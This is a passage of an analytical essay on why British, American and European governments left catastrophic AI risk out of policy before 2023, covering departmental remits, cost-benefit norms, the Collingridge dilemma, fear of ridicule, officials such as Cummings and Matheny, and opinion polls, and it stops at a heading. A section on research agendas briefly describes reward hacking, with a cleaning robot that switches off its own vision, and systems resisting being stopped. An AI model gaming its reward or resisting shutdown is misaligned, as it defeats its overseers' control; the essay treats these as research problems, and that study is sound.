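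Governments that fear each other can still discuss a shared danger. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties during the Cold War. The United States and China both signed the declaration at Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, even though relations between them were worse than in 2017, when China published its AI plan. The rivalry between the two countries therefore better explains why governments emphasized competitiveness than why they left out catastrophic risk.

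Countries with no hope of leading in AI still feared being left behind. The Commission's 2018 strategy estimated private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. British ministers often said that their country ranked third in the world. The AI Now Institute shows how much that position depended on DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Excluding DeepMind lowers Britain's share of citations in the 100 leading recent AI papers from 7.2% to 1.9%. Britain had also fallen from third in the world for computing power in 2005 to tenth, with 1.4% of the total.

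Brexit gave British ministers another reason to talk about growth, since they needed to show some benefit from leaving the EU. Boris Johnson's government called its approach "pro-innovation", and in July 2021 Oliver Dowden, the digital secretary, described leaving as "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". Light rules for AI let him draw a contrast with Brussels that heavy rules against a distant catastrophe would have undermined.

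### Whether remits caused the framing or followed from it

The dates suggest that governments decided how to frame AI before they decided which office would handle it. Britain's industrial strategy came before the Office for AI, and Congress named competitiveness in the same law that created its AI commission. Governments had decided that AI was an industry, so they assigned it to officials responsible for industry. Those officials then wrote more documents about growth, which made the original decision seem natural. The offices' remits are therefore a better explanation for why the framing lasted than for why it began.

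Governments can also change remits quickly. Britain's Cabinet Office split its resilience staff in September 2022 into one group to prepare for emergencies and another to respond to them. The country's new technology ministry published a white paper on "pro-innovation" AI regulation on 29 March 2023, and 26 days later the government announced £100 million for an expert taskforce on safe AI. Its chairman was Ian Hogarth, an investor who in 2018 had predicted an AI arms race. Existing remits did not prevent ministers from acting, but responsibility for AI stayed where it was until ministers had a reason to change it.

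The Lords committee of 2018 also set superintelligence aside, for much the same reasons as the White House had. Like other parliamentary committees, it had no industry to promote. It also had no budget to defend and no growth target, and it could hear from whomever it liked. The need to protect a departmental remit therefore cannot explain its decision.

On the other hand, climate change shows how making a body responsible for a distant problem can keep it on a government's agenda. A 2008 law created an independent Climate Change Committee to advise the British government and report to Parliament, so ministers have to hear about the subject. AI had no such body before 2023. The comparison tends to overstate the importance of ministries' remits, since climate change also had decades of measurements and a large public movement behind it.

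Making a department responsible for a risk doesn't guarantee that the department will act on it. The health department was responsible for pandemics, which ranked among the government's highest priorities for a decade. A large exercise in 2016 found that the country's plans could not cope with a severe outbreak, and officials had not acted on its central lessons when Covid-19 arrived. But pandemics did appear in official documents year after year. If a department had been responsible for catastrophic risk from AI, that risk would probably have appeared there too, even if nobody did much about it.

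The register changed more slowly than the rest of the government. A new edition, published in August 2023, three months before the safety summit, now covered only discrete events that might need an emergency response (Cabinet Office, 2023). Owen (2023) reported in *Climate change dropped from government risk register* that this removed "chronic" risks, including AI. The document still mentioned AI, but the harms it named were disinformation and damage to Britain's economic competitiveness, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. The government later put long-term risks in a separate publication, the Cabinet Office's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered that the government treated AI as a chronic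 risk.

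## The demand for evidence and the shortage of policy levers

Even a department responsible for AI catastrophe would have needed a policy to propose. Officials who want to regulate normally have to show that a product is harming people or soon will, that acting is worth the cost, and that a specific measure, such as a licence, a ban or a reporting duty, would help. Before 2023 nobody could show all of this for superintelligence. On this explanation, an official could half believe Bostrom's warning and still leave it out of a strategy because no recommendation followed from it.

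### The request for a number

The National Science and Technology Council set out the American version of these norms in 2016. Agencies were to weigh the risks that AI might reduce against those it might add, check whether existing rules already covered the problem, and look for rules that cost less to follow if compliance threatened to slow useful inventions. These steps suit self-driving cars. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so regulators have a rate to compare the cars against. But general AI had no accident record, and no agency had rules for it that officials could adapt.

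Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center made the demand for numbers explicit in his submission to the White House that year, part of which MIRI published. He thought it unclear whether a runaway malevolent AI was possible, and argued that "in the absence of any quantifiable risk" officials should not discuss AI in alarming terms. Doomsday scenarios, he wrote, belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He had a point, because the probabilities of disaster from surveys were opinions, which nobody could check against past cases as an insurer would.

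The lack of an estimate didn't mean the risk was zero, though, and officials also lacked a more important estimate, of how much a given policy would change the risk. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and that a licensing scheme costs $1 billion. The scheme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Even someone who put that chance at 10% could not say whether a particular scheme would lower it by that much, by far more or not at all. The scheme might even raise it by driving research to a less careful country. An official could therefore accept the warning and still have no cost-benefit case for any given measure.

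Hagemann also applied his standard only to the risks of advanced AI. He called the benefits "potentially profound", but he put no figure on them either in the passage that MIRI published.

Six years later, British ministers proposed turning a similar preference into an instruction to regulators. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), they proposed to act where there was "clear evidence of real risk or missed opportunities". They would ask regulators to focus on uses of AI that posed "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk", and not to control those whose risk was "low or hypothetical". That wording groups dangers that nobody has measured with dangers that have been measured and found to be small.

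The department used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as one of its examples, and listed their risks as leaks of private data, harmful content and bias copied from the training text. But ministers wanted to regulate how people used AI, not the technology itself. Each regulator would oversee its own sector, starting with guidance or voluntary measures, so a regulator of banks or medicines would have had no reason to examine what a model could do in general. Ministers admitted that AI would sometimes have unexpected effects, and treated this as a reason to keep the rules flexible.

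The British paper is good evidence of what officials considered a proper reason to act. It is weaker evidence that this standard had kept catastrophic risk out of policy, because the paper came late in the period, less than a year after a national strategy proposed work on long-term dangers.

### Whether the policies are the same either way

The American council's main argument in 2016 did not depend on numbers. It held that the best policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. Set out in steps, the argument is:

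1. If the fears are justified, the government should deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term ones.
2. If the fears are not justified, the government should do almost exactly the same.
3. A question should have little influence on policy if the answer would not change what the government does.
4. Therefore, fears about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy.

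The conclusion follows from the premises, just as someone who carries an umbrella every day has no need of a weather forecast. The council left the third step unstated, but it is hard to dispute. The first step is the weak point. The council supported it only by claiming that tackling today's risks is the best way to build capacity for tomorrow's, which is more plausible for some policies than for others.

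| Policy | If the fears are unfounded | If the fears are sound | Worth adopting only if they are sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safety research | Useful for self-driving cars and drones | Essential, and worth far more money | No |
| Security standards | Useful against theft of data and trade secrets | Must be able to stop a hostile state from stealing a model | Only the strictest standards |
| Model evaluations | Useful for finding bias and errors | Must also look for dangerous abilities | Only the tests for dangerous abilities |
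| Reporting of large training runs | Some use in planning research funding | Needed as an early warning | Mostly |
| Licensing of the most capable models | Cost and delay for little benefit | Probably needed at some stage | Yes |

The council was right about safety research and about ordinary security and testing. Its argument fails for licensing, and largely fails for requiring developers to report training runs, the periods of heavy computing in which they build a model. Even where the policy is the same, the right amount of it may differ. For example, an official who took extinction seriously would want many times more safety research than one who only wanted reliable drones.

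The council also recommended steady growth in AI research of all kinds, partly to help the economy. Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. But if the fears of catastrophe are sound, faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, and a government might prefer to speed up only the safety work.

HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence*, published the same month, accepted the council's logic but challenged its assumption that the long-term dangers were far off. This is the best objection. The council's argument was reasonable on its own timeline, since a government with decades to spare can put off licensing until it knows what to license, but it became less reasonable as AI improved. The council planned to watch for milestones but did not say what the government should do when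 one arrived.

Few people pressed the council on this at the time. Most of those who answered the White House's call for comments thought broad regulation of AI unwise. MIRI, which worried about superintelligence more than almost anyone, also advised against "broad regulatory interventions" and called the council's recommendations on general AI reasonable. Because even the most alarmed people asked for so little, whatever their reasons, officials did not have to explain why they had rejected licensing or a ban.

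### Musk's exchange with the governors

Politicians asked for a specific measure in July 2017, when Musk spoke to more than 30 state governors in Rhode Island. He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and warned that governments would be too late if they waited to react, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post. John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, asked how leaders should address something so large, and Musk told him to start by learning as much as possible.

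Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, was less sympathetic. He repeated Musk's own example that people who heard about a colourless, odourless, explosive gas would want to ban it, and then nobody would have natural gas. He still did not understand "what type of regulations, beyond slow down", Musk wanted. Musk proposed an ordinary regulatory agency that would first "gain insight" into what AI companies were doing and then make rules for public safety. Earlier in the session he had gone further, saying that regulators should make every company pause until they were convinced it was safe to proceed, since a company that slowed down alone would be at too great a disadvantage. This would more or less require companies to get a licence, but Musk did not say what they would have to show to get one.

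Tesla wanted to sell cars directly to customers, and CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that the subject came up in Musk's private meetings with three governors that weekend. Unlike a governor who agreed with him about car sales, one who agreed with him about AI did not know which law to change.

Hickenlooper seems to have been in that position, taking the warning seriously but having no measure to propose. In an interview published by KPBS as *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he said he had thought about the warning more than anything else he heard that weekend, but that in the room "no one knew what to say". He suggested that governors from both parties work through possible solutions together, although a state governor was never likely to license a worldwide industry.

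### The Collingridge dilemma

Hickenlooper also saw a drawback to waiting. Once an industry exists, he said, everyone has an interest to protect, and regulating it "means taking away something from somebody who's already got it". David Collingridge, a British historian of science, had described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, and scholars now call it the Collingridge dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's harms to regulate it well, because the effects appear only when people build it into products and use it widely. But by the time the harms are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology. Change is then slower and more expensive, as the think tank Demos Helsinki points out.

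The dilemma is worse for catastrophic AI risk than for most risks from technology. Cars killed people in separate accidents, so governments could learn from the deaths and require seat belts. If people lost control of AI permanently, the evidence that would satisfy a cautious official would come too late to use. Smaller failures might give some warning, but only if they resemble a catastrophic one.

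Governments have long been able to get around the first half of the dilemma by making companies produce the evidence. A drug company has to run trials before it can sell a medicine, and officials don't have to prove that an untested drug is dangerous. The American council came close to this idea in 2016, when it wrote that nobody should deploy a system if developers could not reach "justified confidence" that it was safe and controllable. But none of its recommendations would have required AI companies in general to prove this to a regulator.

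### What advocates were offering

Some people had brought the White House more specific requests than Musk's. In 2016, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute submitted four research topics:

- **Scalable oversight:** how to keep a system behaving as intended when people can rarely check its work.
- **Interruptibility:** how to build a system that has no incentive to resist being stopped.
- **Reward hacking:** how to prevent a system from taking its goal so literally that it does damage.
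- **Value learning:** how a system could work out what people want, given that people are not always rational.

These topics were respectable enough for the council itself to reprint a similar list from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess and so switches off its own vision. A science funder could have invited proposals on any of the four within months. The American government went some way towards this by including a subsection on long-term safety in the research plan it published alongside the council's report. But research grants place no duties on AI companies, and funding all four topics would not have given a government any power to stop a dangerous system.

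Whittlestone and Clark came closer to proposing a policy in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). Clark worked at Anthropic and Whittlestone at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that governments routinely measured inflation and traffic but learned about AI mainly by calling in experts, which was too slow. Officials could instead test systems already on sale, follow scores on standard research benchmarks, and track who controlled the talent, data and computing power. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019. They suggested starting with small pilot projects, such as competitions to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems. Without better information, they predicted, governments would be caught by surprise and make "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed"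 laws.

Officials could have acted on much of this with a modest budget and some technical staff. The proposal also met the council's standard, because checking products for bias and comparing countries' research would be useful even if superintelligence never came. But it offered only limited protection against catastrophe. Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to see more of companies' internal information than an ordinary customer could, so officials might have learned about a secret model only when it went on sale.

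Officials therefore had some levers, though weak ones. Neither the institute's research topics nor the monitoring proposal came with a rule requiring developers to take specific precautions if their systems could do specific dangerous things. Musk's agency might have written such rules, but it would have needed a new law first.

Good measurements are still scarce. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) asks governments to make developers report what their systems can do. It calls the study of how AI might cause catastrophe "nascent" and warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Despite these problems, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and published an assessment of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* describes as the first by any government. Governments can pay for evidence to be collected, so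 their neglect of the subject before 2023 was partly a cause of the lack of evidence as well as a result of it.

### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear accidents

Critics of this explanation reply that governments prepare for other disasters whose likelihood they cannot measure. Health departments stockpile medicines without knowing the chance of a severe pandemic next year, and nuclear regulators license power stations without knowing exactly how likely a reactor is to melt down.

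Pandemics, however, had happened before. Planners could adjust the toll of the 1918 influenza for modern population and medicine, work out how many hospital beds they would need, and then buy vaccines and masks. Pandemic planning therefore shows that governments will prepare for a danger without knowing its probability, but mainly when the danger is familiar, as influenza was for Britain.

Nuclear engineers had few accidents to study, but they understood how reactors worked. Suppose a reactor's main cooling system fails once in 100 years, and the backup fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the reactor loses all cooling about once in 100,000 years. That figure could be badly wrong, since one flood might disable both systems, but a regulator can still use the calculation to decide what to ask for, such as a third pump or a higher sea wall. But nobody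 could list the parts of a general AI and how each might fail, because nobody had built one.

Nuclear technology also depends on a material that governments can control. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how the US Atomic Energy Act, passed after the Second World War, gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and made whole categories of nuclear research secret by default. A government that owns all the fuel can decide who builds a reactor. Congress was acting on a demonstrated danger, because it was thinking mainly of the atomic bomb, which had already destroyed two cities.

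In 2016, AI had no obvious equivalent of uranium, a physical input that governments could restrict. Anyone could copy the software, and much of it ran on chips designed for video games. By 2022, the largest models needed thousands of specialised chips that very few companies could make. That October, weeks before ChatGPT came out, the American government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely to hold back the Chinese military. Officials could evidently limit access to the computing power that the largest AI systems needed when they had a reason they already accepted.

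## Fear of ridicule, and the officials who took the risk seriously

Even an official who had a reason to worry and a measure to propose might have kept quiet, because the subject was embarrassing. Most people knew the idea of machines turning on their makers from films. A civil servant's career depends on a reputation for good judgement, and an official who asked a minister to prepare for superintelligence risked losing that reputation. If the danger was decades away, she would probably retire before anyone could prove her right.

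Fear of ridicule can silence a whole department even when many of its staff are worried. Suppose three of the ten officials at a meeting think the danger is real, and each would speak up if somebody else went first. Nobody goes first, so each of the three concludes that no one else is worried, and the minister leaves thinking that none of her advisers is concerned.

### A subject from the cinema

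Officials who wrote about the risk often brought up science fiction themselves. In 2016 the American council described people losing control of superintelligent machines and remarked that this had "long been the subject of science fiction stories". Hagemann wrote in a submission that year that such scenarios belonged in novels and debating clubs. The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, admitted that general AI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but defended the subject by adding that concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The government probably added this because it expected readers not to take general AI seriously.

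Journalists liked to link the risks of AI to films. Stephanie Mlot (2016), in *White House*, an article for the technology site PCMag, reported on the American council's work under a headline telling readers not to "worry about killer robots", and began with what the movies have taught us. Even the scientists who warned about AI used a film to get attention. When Hawking, Russell and two physicists published their warning in May 2014, the *Independent*'s headline presented it as a comment on *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas.

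The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, studied such stories with the Cambridge centre that Stephen Cave ran. They held four workshops between May 2017 and May 2018 for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, journalists, policymakers and politicians. The society's report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, found that many British news outlets illustrated articles about AI safety with a picture of the Terminator. The reasons were partly commercial. Journalists short of time use stock images, and studios pay for films that resemble earlier successes. The problem may have been mainly Western. The society's 2018 announcement of the report, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter*, pointed out that Japanese fiction more often shows intelligent machines as friends, such as the robot cat Doraemon.

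The workshops' organisers worried mainly that people would be too frightened of AI, not too embarrassed to discuss it. They wrote that "false fears may misdirect public debate" away from bias and privacy, and that ministers might over-regulate or waste time on unnecessary rules. But no government over-regulated superintelligence between 2016 and 2022. If the Terminator influenced officials in those years, it more likely made them avoid the subject.

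The report probably didn't help, because it quoted the 2014 article by Hawking and his colleagues as an example of extravagant hopes for AI. It included their remark that creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history" but left out the next sentence, in which they warned that it might also be the last. A policymaker who read only the report would have thought the four were enthusiastic about AI, when they were warning about it. The report was fairer about nuclear power, noting that some participants thought public fear had helped by making engineers take safety seriously from the start.

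### Johnson's speech and the White House briefing

Boris Johnson's line about "pink-eyed terminators" is the best-known remark on the subject by a head of government in this period. Little of the speech was about machines killing people (Johnson 2019, *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*). Most of it was about data and surveillance, with examples such as a mattress that monitors your nightmares and a fridge that beeps for more cheese. The terminators came just before a joke about synthetic biology producing "terrifying limbless chickens". Johnson then told the story of Prometheus, recalled that people in 1829 had thought the human body could not withstand the speed of a train, and criticised opponents of vaccines, saying "I totally reject this anti-scientific pessimism."

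Johnson had put the fear of AI in the same category as the fear of trains. According to Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019), a news agency report, the speech drew "laughs and baffled looks from delegates". He also made a serious proposal for global principles on new technology and a summit in London the following year, but he justified it by the threat to freedom and privacy.

Johnson could talk about human extinction more earnestly when the subject was climate change, which by 2021 was respectable enough for a prime minister to raise without joking first. In a speech mainly about climate change at the United Nations that September, he quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book on existential risk ranks AI as the greatest danger of the coming century.

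The clearest recorded example of laughter comes from Washington, after ChatGPT's release. In the official White House transcript for 30 March, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter began with the open letter in which Bengio and many others had called for a pause. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) identifies the reporter as Peter Doocy of Fox News. Jean-Pierre answered soberly that the administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* already dealt with a number of the letter's concerns.

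Doocy then quoted an expert from MIRI, who had written that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree that this "does not sound good". She laughed along with the room and complimented him on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She replied that there was a comprehensive process in place, a phrase she used five times in the exchange, and ended by thanking him for the drama. Moments later, another reporter introduced a question about an American detained in Russia as "a little more serious topic".

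The laughter is weaker evidence than it looks, since Doocy's deadpan question was funny and people can laugh at a joke about something that frightens them. Jean-Pierre also said that the administration was taking the matter "very seriously". Her reliance on the Blueprint is stronger evidence. She answered a question about extinction by citing a document about civil rights and product safety, perhaps because she had no other answer.

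### Telling embarrassment from disbelief

Fear of ridicule is hard to prove as a cause because officials who think superintelligence is nonsense and officials who are afraid to mention it both leave it out of their strategies. Jokes about it don't settle the question either, since people joke about what makes them uncomfortable as well as what they dismiss. Better evidence would be an official who worried about it in private but avoided the subject in public.

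Hillary Clinton's 2017 memoir *What Happened* partly supports the idea that fear of ridicule kept politicians quiet about AI risk. She wrote that during her presidential campaign she came home from each trip to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI, and that her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. "Maybe I should have," she added. But she wrote this after losing, when it did her no harm to seem far-sighted, and "the rise of the robots" could have meant lost jobs as well as a threat to human survival.

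Other politicians did talk about the subject. Obama discussed superintelligence with *Wired* in 2016, calmly and at some length, and the council that reported to him had mentioned the possibility of human extinction in print. Neither seems to have been afraid of looking silly. The reason they gave for doing little was that they thought general AI was far off. The writer Calum Chace overstated the change when he declared, after Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, that "the taboo is broken" and that no country's leader had raised existential risk before the previous month.

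### Cummings and Phillips in Downing Street

If ridicule or disbelief was the main obstacle, governments should have done more whenever a believer had power. The best test of this in Britain is Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 to November 2020. He knew the argument before he arrived. In *On the referendum #31*, a March 2019 post on his blog, he covered "AGI safety — the alignment problem", meaning the problem of making a machine's goals match people's, and asked how large a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would have to be.

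In January 2020 Cummings advertised for "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street. He opened the advertisement with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the head of research at MIRI. *Opportunity to work in Downing Street and influence UK*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, said that Cummings was probably receptive to ideas about AI safety and that the jobs could be a chance to change policy.

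Little came of it. Research Professional News' *Ex-adviser corresponded with UKRI leader Walport and successor Leyser* reports that Cummings's emails with successive heads of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, covered AI as well as Covid-19. This confirms his interest in AI but doesn't show that he raised its dangers. The emails also covered his plan for an agency to fund high-risk research, which the government did set up, with an initial budget of £50 million.

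Cummings blames the way prime ministers spend their time. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they are pulled from one crisis to the next, and that nobody works steadily in the background on what matters most. He and his allies tried to change this "in various ways", but by January 2020 he and Johnson disagreed fundamentally about it. The priorities he listed were science and technology, productivity, the Ministry of Defence and procurement. AI safety could come under science and technology, but he did not single it out.

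He was harsher in 2021, after he had left. Asked about general AI, he said the first country to get it might be able to subdue all the others "and destroy us all", the Jersey Evening Post reported. "Nothing like this now will get serious focus in No 10," he said, because the office had become a "branch of entertainment industry" and would stay one until Johnson went.

By then Cummings was trying to bring Johnson down, so he had an obvious motive for saying this. He had also blamed the machinery of government long before he worked in Downing Street. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) recalled in a critical profile that he had called civil servants "hollow men". He therefore explained the neglect of AI the same way he explained most failures of British government. His explanation may still be right. Notably, he complained about a lack of attention rather than ridicule.

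James Phillips, one of the weirdos, arrived in April 2020 to advise the prime minister on science and technology, a few months after finishing a doctorate in neuroscience. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) wrote that his team often spoke to AI researchers and grew increasingly concerned. He wrote that some of these researchers worked for technology companies and thought superintelligence was much nearer than the public debate suggested, and that some were frightened of their own work.

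This testimony is valuable because it suggests that people near the prime minister had heard shorter timelines than the published surveys gave. But Phillips published it in October 2023, a week before the British summit, in an article calling for regulation, and he did not describe any proposal on AI that his team had made in office. By 2023 he was proposing audits before a model's release, an independent body to assess risks, a cap on the computing power used in training, switches to shut models down and an international laboratory. In *Should we fear AI?* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023), he said that talk of superintelligence "can seem very abstract" and not very dangerous. Seeming abstract is a different problem from being embarrassing, though it also makes a danger easier to ridicule.

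In Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, Phillips described officials dismissing his team over Covid tests rather than AI. He said government rules favoured very accurate laboratory tests. His team argued that a quick test that caught only half of infections would find far more cases if everybody took it than a nearly perfect test given to few people. Officials replied, in effect, "Look at this group of weirdos and misfits in Number 10." He thought they lacked the scientific training to judge the argument and so relied on official advice from international bodies.

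The team won that dispute in July 2020, after about three months. Phillips spent a Sunday afternoon writing 20 pages on what critics would have to refute, and Cummings called a meeting with the chief scientific adviser, the deputy chief medical officer and others, who agreed with him. Ridicule had delayed the decision but not prevented it. Unlike people warning about superintelligence, the team was asking for something specific, had reasoning that experts could check in one meeting, and was responding to a threat that had already killed thousands of people.

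### Matheny in Washington

Jason Matheny had a more conventional career than either of them. He had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. He later ran IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021 he joined the White House, held senior posts on technology and national security for about a year, and then left to run RAND, a large research institute.

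Matheny has said much less publicly than Cummings, so the evidence in his case is his career rather than his own account of what he tried or what stood in his way. His early interest in human extinction clearly did not make him a laughing stock, since successive administrations gave him responsibility. Yet the letter introducing the commission's final report did not mention loss of control over AI. Congress had set the commission's remit, and Matheny, as one of fifteen members, could not have rewritten it.

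He may have decided that he could best reduce the risk by working on subjects his colleagues already cared about, such as computer chips and laboratory security. The government announced restrictions on chip sales to China three months after he left, and he may have helped prepare them. If so, concern about catastrophe would have influenced American policy without appearing in any document, and historians would miss it by counting mentions of extinction. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the Chinese military gave the government ample reason to restrict chips.

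### The British sentence of 2021

Britain's *National AI Strategy* did say, near its end, that the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. An earlier passage, in the introductory part, also calls it critical to "take seriously the possibility of AGI". The drafters linked that passage to Dafoe and Russell's article answering Etzioni, presumably to show that respectable scientists were worried.

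The last two of the strategy's ten actions on governing AI concerned these dangers. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, including by checking how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would also work with defence and security staff and leading researchers to "understand how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". Neither action had a deadline or a budget, whereas the first action, a paper on regulation, was due in early 2022. When ministers set out their approach to regulation in July 2022, they steered regulators away from "hypothetical" risks.

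The strategy doesn't name its drafters, so nobody can check what they tried to include or whom they blame for the result. But the text is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the ridicule explanation, because two government departments let a sentence about non-aligned general AI appear under their names a year before ChatGPT. The drafters had to be apologetic about the subject but could still include it. Turning the sentence into policy was much harder.

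### Why belief was not enough

Cummings, Phillips, Matheny and the British drafters all took the risk seriously, or said they did, yet little policy on catastrophic AI followed before 2023. Having some officials who believed in the risk was therefore not enough. A majority might have succeeded where these few failed, though, and Cummings had only 16 months, most of them taken up by Brexit and the pandemic. They may also have barely tried. An official who expects colleagues to laugh may never propose a policy, in which case fear of ridicule would be part of the cause.

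Phillips and Cummings overcame mockery during Covid, and the episode suggests that to do so they needed a specific request, an argument that outside experts would endorse and a prime minister who was already paying attention. On superintelligence, the experts disagreed, there was no agreed request, and Johnson was interested in other things. Cummings may have made the subject harder to raise, since officials who disliked him could dismiss it as one of his enthusiasms.

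The embarrassment also persisted after the British government began to act on the risk. In November 2024, in the House of Lords debate *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Lord Strasburger warned that people might lose control of AI and that it might wipe them out. In case his colleagues thought he was "off with the fairies", he directed them to the paragraph of a committee report that acknowledged the possibility. By then Britain had held its summit and had been running an AI Safety Institute for a year.

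## Low public concern about AI catastrophe in opinion polls

Cummings complained that AI would never get serious attention in Downing Street. Prime ministers usually find time for issues that anger voters, and superintelligence was not one of those issues before 2023. On this explanation, politicians ignored the risk because nobody would have rewarded them for tackling it.

The argument holds even if some voters think AI is dangerous. Suppose 16% of voters are very worried that AI could end the human race, which was the American figure in 2015, but only one in 50 of them would change their vote over it. A politician who took up the subject would gain about 0.3% of the electorate, and could easily lose more by seeming to neglect hospitals or prices.

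Pollsters measure how many people share a worry separately from how much it matters to them. They measure agreement by describing the worry and asking people whether they share it. They measure salience by asking people to name the country's biggest problems without prompting, or to rank the worry against others. Someone can agree with a worry that an interviewer has just described and soon forget it.

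### What people said when asked

Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, soon after the warnings by Hawking and Musk. Interviewers asked respondents how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and another 28% somewhat worried. The question came straight after others about armed drones and machines running nuclear power plants, which may have raised these figures. Three in ten respondents had never heard of AI before the call.

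Of respondents who had not gone beyond high school, 54% were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. Senior officials are nearly all graduates and mostly work with other graduates, so they may have underestimated how common the worry was.

Four years later, Scott Rasmussen's polling firm found that 57% of American voters considered AI at least somewhat of a threat to the human race and 43% did not, according to Hot Air's *Poll* (2019). The figures add up to 100%, so voters apparently couldn't answer that they didn't know, which would have raised both numbers.

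In Europe the main polls were the Eurobarometer surveys, which the European Commission pays for. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 91% of Europeans agreed in 2012 that robots need careful management, and 89% agreed in the next survey. In both surveys, 70% thought that robots steal people's jobs. The 2017 survey added AI to the statement about careful management, and 88% agreed.

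"Careful management" could mean anything from preventing extinction to keeping a robot arm away from a factory worker, so these figures don't show what action people wanted. The questions also followed the European Commission's own interests. In December 2019 the directorate-general that later drafted the AI Act commissioned interviews with 27,498 people. The Commission announced that half of them thought AI could do the most good in healthcare, and that 80% wanted to know when a digital service was using it. Officials who ask only about subjects they already handle are unlikely to learn about people's other worries.

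### How people ranked the risk

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe 2019), from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reported the most thorough survey of the period. It polled 2,000 American adults through YouGov in June 2018. Each person considered five dangers drawn at random from a list of 15, and estimated how likely each was within ten years and how much damage it would do. Respondents rated harm from AI and harm from synthetic biology among the least likely and least damaging. They were more worried about natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather.

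Zhang and Dafoe also asked about 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage as AI spread. Respondents rated how important each one was and how likely it was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years. On average they considered all 13 at least somewhat important, but their likelihood ratings fell into rough groups.

| Perceived likelihood | Problems included |
|---|---|
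| Highest | Data privacy, surveillance, AI-assisted cyber attacks, fake content online |
| About 7% lower | Self-driving cars, machines acting against their users' values, bias in hiring, an arms race with China, medical diagnosis, unemployment |
| About another 5% lower | Bias in criminal justice, failures of critical AI systems |

The last item described an accident that kills at least a tenth of humanity. People rated it slightly less important than machines acting against their users' values, where the example was a robot injuring someone at work. They presumably rated it lower because they thought it unlikely, since hardly anyone would think an injury at work matters more than 800 million deaths.

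Yet many of the same people were pessimistic about advanced AI when Zhang and Dafoe asked about it directly. Twelve per cent expected machines that outperform people at almost all economically useful tasks to be "extremely bad" for humanity, possibly causing extinction, and another 22% expected them to be bad on balance. Only 26% expected a good outcome. The median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028, decades earlier than most AI researchers expected them, so the public's low concern didn't come from a belief that they were far off.

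These answers are hard to reconcile with the low ranking of AI among global dangers. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have expected the machines soon but the harm later. Many respondents had also probably never thought about the subject and answered on the spot. Taken literally, their estimates implied that about eight of the 15 global disasters would strike within ten years. Most of those asked about AI did not realise that Google Search and Google Translate used it.

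In 2016, Crawford complained that the loudest voices warning about superintelligence were affluent white men. She may have been right about the loudest voices, but in the survey, women and people in lower-income households were more uneasy. Support for developing such machines was 25% among women and 39% among men, and it was 24% in households earning under $30,000 a year and 47% in those earning over $100,000.

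### What people named without prompting

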